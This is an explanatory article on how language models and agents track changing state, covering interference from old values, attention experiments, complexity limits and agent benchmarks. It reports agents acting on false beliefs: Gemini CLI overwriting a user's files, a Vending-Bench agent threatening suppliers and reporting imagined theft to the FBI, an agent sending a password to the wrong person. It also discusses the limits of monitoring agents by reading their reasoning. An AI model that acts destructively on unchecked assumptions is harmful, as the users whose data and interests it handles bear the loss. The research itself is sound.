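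The benchmark's hardest part is a set of warehouse and software-release logs. Sixteen slots each hold one item, and each operation cycles the items in two, three or four slots. Some operations have no effect because they are marked as aborted or as belonging to a test environment. After 2,048 operations, the model has to identify the item in a given slot. The prompt contains the starting state, the rules and the whole log. As a control, the researchers also asked the question with a snapshot of the final state.

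| Model | Full log | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens without answering. In the other 13, it named an item that had been in the slot earlier. It is doubtful that this is the same error in a harder setting, as Guo and colleagues treat it. In the address example, the current value appears next to the word "address", but in these logs no line gives a slot's current item, so the model has to work it out. Nearly every item will have passed through nearly every slot, so even a wrong guess would usually be an "old value".

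One of the published failures supports this reading. Opus traced the slot's contents backwards through 210 moves without a mistake, then picked the wrong slot at the next one. This was a slip in a long calculation, with no clear sign that the model was drawn to an old value. The models had no tools, whereas an agent with a command line could replay the log with a short program.

In a variant with 1,024 lines, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus got 12 of 17 right, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect was written in the log at the point where it happened. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

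The results for frontier models therefore concern two different abilities. Models such as GPT-5 can pick the latest of hundreds of explicitly stated values, at least when they have to report only one. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 still often fail to reconstruct a value that the text never states.

### What happens inside the model

Outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of GPT or Claude, so all the evidence about causes comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Guo and colleagues first checked whether the current value was still available inside the model when it answered with an old one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's final-layer vector and assigns a probability to each of 21 possible values. In dialogues where the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B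 and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With randomly reassigned labels, it gave 3% to 6%.

So the information about the current value had reached the last layer. This doesn't show that the model was using it, since the researchers trained the probe specifically to find it. After an adjustment for prompt length, the probabilities were about 7 points lower when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly, so the failures involved some loss of this information.

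The researchers next measured the attention on old values as a share of the attention on old and current values together. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Across five small models, contradictory updates shifted attention towards old values compared with prompts of equal length that had no contradiction, even when the models answered correctly. This shift, which the researchers call "attention drift", is therefore common but doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

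To test for a cause, they took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and built a matching version of each that it got right. The matching version had the same values in the same positions, but the earlier ones belonged to variables with different names. They then copied parts of the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the gap between the scores of the current and old answers returned to its successful level:

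| Part copied from the successful run | Gap restored |
|---|---|
| Early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |

Copying the old assignments' keys closed about half of the gap, but copying the current assignment's key made the problem worse. In these prompts, the problem was mainly how well the old assignments matched the question, and the model determined the answer late.

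Pythia-160M, a model small enough to test head by head, gave similar results. Removing the attention heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of its old-value errors, compared with 9% for randomly chosen heads. Repairing the key of the updated value corrected 93% of failures when the question came straight after the update. The same repair corrected only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. A model can therefore encode an update correctly and still fail to use it later. But Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and it is not known whether the strongest models fail in the same way.

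### The arithmetic of competition

Guo and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of these errors, based on a model with one attention layer. It copies a value with a probability equal to the attention on that value, and attention follows the softmax formula. If the current value has score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, then among these values the current one gets the share

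$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the current value's score is higher than each old value's by 0.5. The share becomes $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5} + k)$:

| Old values ($k$) | Share of the current value | Share of each old value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 45% | 27% |
| 8 | 17% | 10% |

The 0.5 is invented, so the table illustrates the account but contains no measurements from a real model. The current value's score stays the same, but its share falls because each additional old value takes part of the total. To keep the share at 62% with eight old values, the lead would have to grow from 0.5 to about 2.6.

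In every row, though, the current value has the largest single share. The models in the overwrite tests always produced the most likely next token, and a one-layer model that did this would give the right answer in all three cases. The number of old values alone therefore can't explain the errors. Either at least one old value must get a higher score than the current one, or later layers must combine the old values.

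An old value can score higher than the current one because, under rotary encoding, the score is a sum of waves that rise and fall with distance. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 positions. A current value at distance 1 outweighs an old one at distance 5 by about 6 to 1, but if both move five positions further away, the old value outweighs the current one by the same ratio. Real models combine many waves and can learn to track order, so the example shows only that the encoding doesn't guarantee that recent values score higher. In one head of Pythia-160M, the current value's score was on average 1.70 above the strongest old value's when the model answered correctly, and 0.26 below it when the model answered with an old value.

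### Redirecting attention and removing old values

If misplaced attention causes the error, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues used a rule-based program to find the current and old values in each dialogue. Just before the model answered, they added $\beta$ to the current value's attention scores in selected heads and subtracted $\beta$ from the old values' scores. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$. In the example with eight old values, a $\beta$ of 1 would raise the current value's share from 17% to 60%.

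For five models, the program adjusted $\beta$ for each dialogue, while two others used a fixed $\beta$. The researchers also tried stating the current value in a message before the question.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
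| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed $\beta$) | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed $\beta$) | 41% | 42% | 99% |

Redirecting attention left at least 98% of the originally correct answers correct. Using random heads or random positions gave no comparable gain, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that attention controls which value these models return. The exception is Qwen2.5-14B, where the method corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors. The fixed setting may be the cause, since nobody tried the adjustable version on that model.

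Redirecting attention to the current value is a weak practical fix because the program must already know that value and could give the answer itself. The method also relies on dialogues with fixed vocabulary and phrasing, and on access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. Those users can add a reminder, but Llama-3.1-8B was still wrong about a third of the time with one.

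Another option is to remove the old value, since standard attention has no mechanism for suppressing it (*Learning to Forget*, 2026). Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (*Positions Are Not Facts*, 2026) tried hiding replaced values in the key-value cache. All eight models then favored the new value more strongly, but six sometimes gave the wrong unit or failed to stop writing. Keeping the unit visible solved this.

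Old records also leave traces in the entries for later text, because the model computed those entries while the old records were still visible. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed the entries, accuracy on questions about the past fell by 20 to 41 points. An agent may still need the old address, for example to work out where last month's parcel went.

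## Working out the present state from a series of events

The customer in the address example stated each new address in full, so the agent only had to find the latest one. Often an agent learns only that something changed, for example that someone flipped a setting, and isn't given the new position. It then has to start from the last known position and apply every later change, which researchers call state tracking.

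### Replaying a history by hand

Suppose a folder holds three files, each either locked or unlocked. The agent learns which files are locked at the start. Later, it receives notices that a background job has toggled a lock, switching it to the opposite setting. The notices don't give the new setting.

| Step | Text added to the context | alpha.log | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting values of all three files | unlocked | locked | locked |
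| 1 | Notice: beta.log toggled | unlocked | unlocked | locked |
| 2 | Agent's own note: "beta.log is unlocked" | unlocked | unlocked | locked |
| 3 | Notice: gamma.log toggled | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| 4 | Notice: beta.log toggled | unlocked | locked | unlocked |

Only the second column is in the context. The other columns come from replaying the events. The agent's note was correct at step 2, and the notice at step 4 made it false. But the note is still the latest explicit statement about beta.log. Relying on the latest stated value worked for the address, but here it would lead the agent to treat a locked file as unlocked. The older starting value happens to be right because two toggles cancel out.

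There is a shortcut for toggles. Write 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked. If $v$ is the last value known for certain and $n$ toggles followed it, the present value is $(v + n) \bmod 2$. Only the parity of $n$ matters, that is, whether it is odd or even. But missing a single toggle reverses the answer. If a model misses each toggle independently with probability $\varepsilon$, it is right whenever the number of misses is even, which has probability

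$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)^n\right).$$

If a model has a 1% chance of missing each toggle, it gets the final state right 97% of the time after 3 toggles, 68% after 50 and 51% after 200, which is barely better than guessing.

Swaps have no such shortcut because their order matters. If a ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to cup 2.

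### How much a model can compute before it answers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer history adds parallel work but no layers. Replaying the events in order is serial, because each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can therefore track a long history only if its layers can compute the present state by some shortcut.

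Theorists describe this limit with circuit classes. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. NC¹ limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

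In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) place transformers in the complexity class TC⁰, along with several common state-space models, which carry forward a state of fixed size. Composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is complete for another class, NC¹. Li, Guo and Andreas explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) that any other tracking task in the same family can therefore be converted into this one. If a transformer of fixed depth could compose these permutations for histories of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Researchers believe the two classes differ, which would make this impossible, but that has not been proved.

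*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides tracking tasks into four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| A value that never changes | A file's creation date |
| Overwriting with a stated value | The delivery address |
| A new value that depends on the old one | Toggling a lock |
| Exchanging values between variables | Swapping cups |

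The paper proves that one idealised transformer can handle the whole third level. It handles toggles by counting them and taking the remainder after dividing by two. The proof assumes that the transformer's numbers become more precise as the history grows, so that it can represent large counts. With coarser arithmetic, standard attention can't handle even all of the second level. Transformers can therefore be proved to handle toggles only under favourable assumptions.

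A solution that exists in theory may also be hard to learn through training. Hahn and Rofin found in earlier work that transformers have difficulty learning functions whose answer changes when a single input changes, and parity is an extreme case. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that small transformers trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments did not generalise reliably to much longer sequences on any of the first three levels. When the sequences included swaps, the transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths.

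### Written reasoning and short histories

Written reasoning gives a model more serial steps, because each token it writes starts another pass through the layers with the results so far in the input. An agent can write "beta.log: locked; toggled, so unlocked; toggled again, so locked", and then only has to apply each change to the last state it wrote.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem that a circuit of size $T$ can solve. It also reports large gains from written reasoning on permutation tasks, especially in models with few layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates the gain to the number of steps. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result, transformers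 that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

The limits on fixed-depth transformers apply to a single model that must be right for histories of every length, so they don't rule out success on short ones. Combining 1,024 swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, gives a single permutation after 10 rounds. A model with several dozen layers might be deep enough to do this, although training may not find such a method.

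Models can also fail when the history is short. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 language models tracked updates without writing out intermediate results. The models got 84.9% of single arithmetic steps right, but only 31.7% of the questions that asked for one number after three to seven updates. If each step independently had an 84.9% chance of being right, a model would get five in a row right about 44% of the time, so errors on single steps probably don't explain the whole drop. No model exceeded 10% with 50 or more updates.

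### Frontier models on longer histories

The strongest models still have trouble with long histories. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well when each assignment stated the new value. On swaps and on updates that depended on the old value, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Swaps are much harder in theory than those updates, but the models failed on both, so the theoretical difference is a poor guide to where current models fail.

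*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared state tracking with recall in 30 models. One task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. After a long series of swaps, the model has to locate the balls on one table. At 512,000 tokens, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly perfect recall but often did no better than simple guessing strategies on cup swaps, coin counts and stock orders. Other tasks are closer to an agent's work, such as reproducing a few lines of a file after a series of edits to the code.

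More reasoning did not solve the problem. Open models with a reasoning mode sometimes improved when Yen and colleagues raised the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but they gained little or nothing from 32,000. Many of these models wrote out the operations one by one until they ran out of tokens, and one Qwen model had reached operation 817 when its budget ended. Since each swap involves a randomly chosen table, only about one in 100 concerns the table in the question, so a model that first picked out the relevant swaps would have far less to do. The researchers also told the models not to rely on code, but an agent with a command line could use it for this task.

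### Fresh reasoning and retained reasoning

In these benchmarks a model only has to give an answer, whereas an agent has to act. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a small file system to study how an agent's reasoning affects its actions when the state keeps changing. The system contains three log files and a report, and the first message lists which of them are locked. The agent issues one command per turn, for at most eight turns. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent is told which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. It can check a file's lock, but this uses up a turn.

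All observations and commands stay in the context, so the agent always has enough information to work out the state of every lock. The researchers varied whether the agent reasons before each command by switching reasoning on or off in the same model. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier writing stays in the context: only the commands, the commands and the short notes in its replies, or the full reasoning as well.

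The table shows the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked file. The system refuses these commands, but attempting one still breaks the rule.

| Reasoning before each command | Earlier writing kept | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
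| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the benefit came from reasoning at the current step. In the eight-turn runs, fresh reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 20.9 percentage points, even though the harness deleted it before the next turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without it, so the agents didn't lower the rate by doing less.

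Keeping the reasoning helped more in the sixteen-turn runs, which had seven toggles, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the short notes made no difference. *Computation, Not Memory* is therefore a title that fits the short episodes better than the long ones. All observations also stayed in the context, and old reasoning may help more when an agent's harness removes or summarises observations.

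Keeping their earlier writing also helped agents that did no new reasoning. On 400 saved decisions, keeping all of it cut Qwen3.5-9B's violations from 39 to 5. But part of that improvement came from moving fewer files. The agent made only 24 safe moves of log files, compared with 67 for an agent that did new reasoning and kept only its commands.

The experiment tests more than state tracking. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were on files last stated to be "locked" and not toggled since. The agent broke the rule in these cases even though it had nothing to work out. There were no violations before the first toggle, so the notices may have disrupted its use of facts that had not changed, but Mouseli and Moayedi did not test this explanation.

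### When a later event makes a note wrong

To test retained notes directly, the researchers found moments when the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked. They compared its next command with and without a new notice that the job had toggled that file, which meant the file was now locked and the note was wrong. The table shows how often the agent moved the file in 75 such cases per model, with its notes still in the context.

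| Model | Reasoning before the command | Moves while the note is correct | Moves after the toggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly responded to the notice. The same agent made only 10 unsafe moves when the harness kept just its commands, so the note itself contributed to the errors. The difference between 31 and 21 unsafe moves understates the effect of fresh reasoning, because the agent that reasoned was more willing to move the file while that was allowed, and the notice cut its moves by more than half. Qwen3.5-9B nearly stopped moving the file when it reasoned, and in 36 of the 75 cases it checked the lock instead.

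In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the job had already toggled the same file, and the agent wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 of them, the agent wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". It may have confused the new notice with the earlier one. The researchers therefore labelled each notice with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", and added a sentence explaining that each notice was a separate event. Unsafe moves fell to 13, from 26 in a rerun of the original wording. The first run of that wording had given 21, so small differences between these counts mean little. The labels had no clear effect on the agent that acted without reasoning.

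### A correct state table and swapped reasoning

If an agent's only problem were working out the locks, giving it a correct list of them should solve it. In 400 saved histories per model, Mouseli and Moayedi put an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command and let the agent act without reasoning.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
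|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 | 21 / 52 |
| Accurate state table | 32 / 101 | 20 / 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 2 / 46 |

The table of file locks made each attempt safer, but the agents made more than twice as many attempts, so the number of violations did not fall. Qwen3-8B checked locks 18 times instead of 155 and often moved files that the table listed as locked. Its own reasoning apparently did more than the table, such as connecting each lock to the commands that the task allowed. The researchers didn't combine the table with fresh reasoning, so it is unclear how well the agent would do with both. The content of the reasoning mattered, since neither a row of dots of the same length nor reasoning from an unrelated episode helped.

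To test how closely the action follows that content, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. They generated reasoning for each history, then swapped the reasoning within each pair. With the reasoning written for the locked history, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly.

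The researchers swapped "locked" and "unlocked" wherever the reasoning explicitly gave the file's state, but left the original plan in the rest of the reasoning. This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one edited example, the reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with the conclusion that the agent should not touch it, and the agent left it alone. The agent's action seems to depend mainly on the conclusion about what to do.

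The models differed when the file's lock had changed since the start. Qwen3-8B still followed swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B's own reasoning reduced unsafe moves from 98 to 7 across 303 pairs but did not increase correct moves. Swapping its reasoning changed little.

### Reading the reasoning and asking about the state

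Some developers monitor agents by reading their reasoning, which is useful only if the reasoning is related to the action. The swap experiment is good evidence that it can be, at least in these models. But a monitor that looks only for bad intentions would miss errors like Qwen3-8B's 21 unsafe moves, in which the agent tried to follow the rule but applied it to the wrong state. To catch these errors, the monitor would have to work out the locks itself and compare them with the agent's conclusion. In this environment, a simple program that replays the history recovers every lock exactly.

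A monitor also needs the reasoning the agent wrote just before the action, because reasoning from an earlier turn may be based on a state that has since changed. By default, the chat formats of both Qwen models remove old reasoning from later prompts, so the final prompt of a session may not contain the reasoning behind an earlier command. A developer who wants to investigate that command has to save the reasoning separately.

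Asking the agent about the state gives only limited information. The researchers asked whether a given file was currently locked and compared the probabilities of the answers "locked" and "unlocked". Their measure is the chance that the model leans more towards "locked" for a locked file than for an unlocked one, so guessing gives 50%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 99% when the file had not been toggled since its last stated value. After an odd number of toggles it scored 28%, below chance, because its answers favoured the outdated value. Its own reasoning raised this to 77%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 56% after an odd number of toggles, with or without reasoning.

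A model can answer a question about the current state correctly and still act unsafely. Qwen3-8B answered almost perfectly about files whose locks had not changed, but when it acted without reasoning, most of its violations involved those files. To see why, the researchers took internal activity from a run in which a file was locked and copied it into a run in which the file was unlocked. In the middle layers, the answer depended mostly on activity at the words of the question, while the action depended more on activity elsewhere in the history. A question can therefore prompt the model to work out something it would not have used when choosing a command.

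It is uncertain how far these findings apply to deployed agents. Both main models are small and come from one developer, and the task involves four files. Fresh reasoning reduced violations in every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but by 11.5 percentage points in the largest, compared with 20.5 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Yen and colleagues tested frontier models and found that tracking long histories is hard for larger models too. However, they did not swap a model's reasoning or compare its answers about the state with its actions, so their results don't show whether larger models' actions follow their reasoning as closely.

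## Mistaken beliefs about the agent's own actions

In the file-lock experiment, a background job changed the locks and the agent received a notice each time. An agent can also be wrong about its own actions. It may run a command to create a folder, see no error message and carry on as if the folder existed, even though the command failed. "Mistaken belief" here means only that the agent's text or later commands are based on something false.

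An agent may believe a command worked when it failed, either because the command produced no error message or because the harness didn't pass the message on. A command can also succeed but do something the agent did not intend. Sometimes the agent records an intention as a result, for instance by writing "the config is updated" when it has only decided to update it. The false statement then stays in the context, and the agent may plan its next steps around it.

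### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had destroyed his files. He had asked it to move the files from his coding work with Claude, according to a Mashable report carried by Slashdot (*Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*). According to the summary of his account in the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1178*), the agent's command to create a directory failed, the agent continued as if the directory existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files.

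Move commands can do this because many systems treat a destination that doesn't exist as a new name for the file. If "archive" is a folder, moving a.txt to "archive" puts the file inside it, but if nothing has that name, these systems rename a.txt to "archive". The table shows what happens to three files, with invented names, in the reported sequence.

| Command | What the agent takes to be true | What is on the disk afterwards |
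|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "archive" | An empty folder exists | a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, but no folder |
| Move a.txt to "archive" | The folder holds a.txt | A file named "archive" with a.txt's contents, plus b.txt and c.txt |
| Move b.txt to "archive" | The folder holds a.txt and b.txt | A file named "archive" with b.txt's contents, plus c.txt |
| Move c.txt to "archive" | The folder holds all three files | A file named "archive" with c.txt's contents |

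A reply such as "1 file moved" would be accurate whether the file was moved into a folder or renamed, so the replies give the agent no reason to doubt that the folder exists. Listing the directory after the first command would have revealed the problem before any harm. The first move only renames a.txt, and no data is lost until the second.

Much of this sequence is inference. The database entry and the press coverage both rely on Gupta's account, so neither confirms it independently, and the entry uses the words "reportedly" and "allegedly". The agent's explanation was a guess. It wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that its moves had sent the files "to an unknown location", as quoted on frontpage, a site with a copy of the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post. Overwriting would better explain why one file survived, but it requires a move command that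 replaces existing files without asking, and some commands don't.

People in that discussion disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an agent why it made a mistake. One commenter dismissed the answers as role-play. Another replied that the model can at least search a long context faster than a person can, and added that some coding tools don't report failed terminal commands to the model. Without that report, the model could reread the whole context and still not find the cause of its mistake.

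### Expected results taken for actual ones

Some actions take effect only after a delay, and an agent may act as if the result has already happened. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark from Andon Labs, had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and sent a sub-agent (a second agent with its own tools) to fill the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. At each step, the model received the last 30,000 tokens of the history, and it had tools for keeping notes.

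The failed runs usually went wrong after the agent ordered stock. It received an email with an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date it assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to load them. If the goods were still due later that day, the sub-agent reported errors. The agent could have waited for the delivery email or checked the inventory again, but it looked for another explanation.

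In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent decided that the business was failing and sent emails announcing its closure. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, which was good evidence that the business was still open. But the agent treated the closure it had announced as a fact, so it interpreted the fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

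| | Mean net worth at the end | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Each model had five runs. Sonnet's average was more than twice the human's result, but in at least one run it sold nothing. A full memory doesn't seem to explain the collapses. Sonnet's history reached its limit around day 51 on average, and its sales stopped around day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between these two dates was only 0.17. Nine averages are weak evidence, but in the transcripts, too, the cause more often seems to be a misread delivery date than a lost fact.

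Newer models have long since replaced all of these. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that the later edition, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and includes an Arena in which several agents compete. It also notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A higher balance in the new edition would therefore not by itself show that agents had stopped mistaking expected deliveries for actual ones.

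### Evidence that the agent overlooks

Agents sometimes continue as if an action worked even when the latest observation clearly shows that it did not. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two people about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson but got the click command wrong. The page still showed the chat with Mike, but the agent continued as if it had switched chats, and it sent Mark's password to Mike.

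Mistakes like this are hard to study because two runs of the same task rarely go the same way. The researchers ran agents in six existing test environments and picked moments when the context contained enough evidence for the right decision. They saved everything the model would receive at each of these moments, used OpenAI's o4-mini to write variations, and asked a range of models for the next action. o4-mini then rated each action as faithful to the context, incomplete or hallucinated. The table shows the share it rated as hallucinated in three kinds of situation.

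| Model | Action lacked its expected effect | History of repeated actions | History of actions that returned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% | 32.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 34.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.4% | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 45.9% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 36.5% | 21.3% | 7.0% |

The middle column concerns agents that keep trying the same thing when they should try something else. Agents can also redo work they have already finished. In the discussion on frontpage, a programmer said that Claude started on a to-do item that was already ticked off, and deleted the existing database code before rewriting it.

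Zhang and colleagues chose situations likely to cause errors, so their rates don't show how often agents make these mistakes in ordinary use. The ratings are also imprecise, since o4-mini agreed with human raters on only about 76% of a sample of 160. DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than its ordinary one in all three situations, which is consistent with the file-lock experiment, where fresh reasoning helped. However, neither DeepSeek model was tested on all the saved contexts, because some were too long for them.

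### Tool replies that give the new state, and reading back

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, collected 142 failed runs from five agent benchmarks and identified where each first went wrong. In the file-system tasks, agents sometimes lost track of which directory they were in and ran commands in the wrong one. This accounted for 23% of GPT-4.1's failures on these tasks and 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's. A tool can prevent some false beliefs of this kind by including the new state, such as the current directory, in its reply.

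The researchers changed the command that switches directories so that its reply named the new directory and listed its contents. An agent could then read its location from the latest reply instead of working it out from earlier moves. GPT-4.1's failures of this kind fell from three to one in 30 tasks. This is weak evidence because the numbers are tiny and the researchers made all their tool improvements at once.

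A change to a medical-records tool had a clearer effect. By default, the tool returned only some of a patient's records, and agents often carried on as if they had retrieved them all. The researchers added the total number of records and the number returned to the tool's reply. GPT-4.1's failures to find the necessary information fell from ten to none. Four runs then failed after reaching the token or turn limit, in some cases because of the additional records.

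If a tool doesn't report the new state, the agent can read it back, for example by listing a folder after creating it or opening a file after editing it. If 1% of an agent's writes fail silently, the chance of at least one such failure in 50 writes is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Reading back after every write would catch most of these failures but could require 50 extra tool calls. The agent can make fewer calls by reading back only before a step that would be hard to undo, such as deleting the original after making a copy.

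Reading back can also give false reassurance. An agent in the wrong directory might write notes.txt there, open notes.txt and find exactly the text it expected. Using the file's full path avoids this. An accurate check can also become outdated, for example when other people change the result afterwards. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then spent weeks sending the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over a delivery that had come. The agent needed to check again later.

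Backlund and Petersson noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked its sub-agent what it had done, while the other models generally assigned work without following up. Sonnet also earned the most. Checking may have helped, but Sonnet differed from them in many other ways.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

A false belief causes more errors when later steps depend on it, as in the Gemini case. Errors in the context might also make a model less accurate on steps that don't depend on them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a simple adding task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The model has a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

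The researchers judged each update against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a single error didn't make all later turns count as wrong. For example, if the total is 40 and the next number is 7, an answer of 48 counts as an error. If the next number is then 5, an answer of 53 counts as correct.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, the number of steps it can complete without any error with probability $s$ is

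$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If accuracy per step stays constant, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error at 99% accuracy, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, so the constant-accuracy estimate is too optimistic.

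A longer context or the model's own earlier errors could cause this decline. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models had become less accurate by then even with an error-free history, which suggests that length affects accuracy. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

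Sinha and colleagues varied the errors while keeping the number of turns fixed, so their results are strong evidence that the errors themselves cause harm in these models. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how much this feedback could matter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate with an error-free history, and suppose that each percentage point of errors in the history adds $\lambda$ points to it. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the long-run error rate $r$ satisfies $r = \varepsilon + \lambda r$, so

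$$r = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \lambda}.$$

If the initial error rate is 2%, the long-run rate is 4% when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 20% when $\lambda$ is 0.9. These values are invented, and the effect may not be linear in a real model.

Qwen3 models in their thinking mode, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when all the previous answers were wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The researchers suggest that the training may make a model less likely to continue the pattern in its context, and that removing old reasoning may make each turn more independent.

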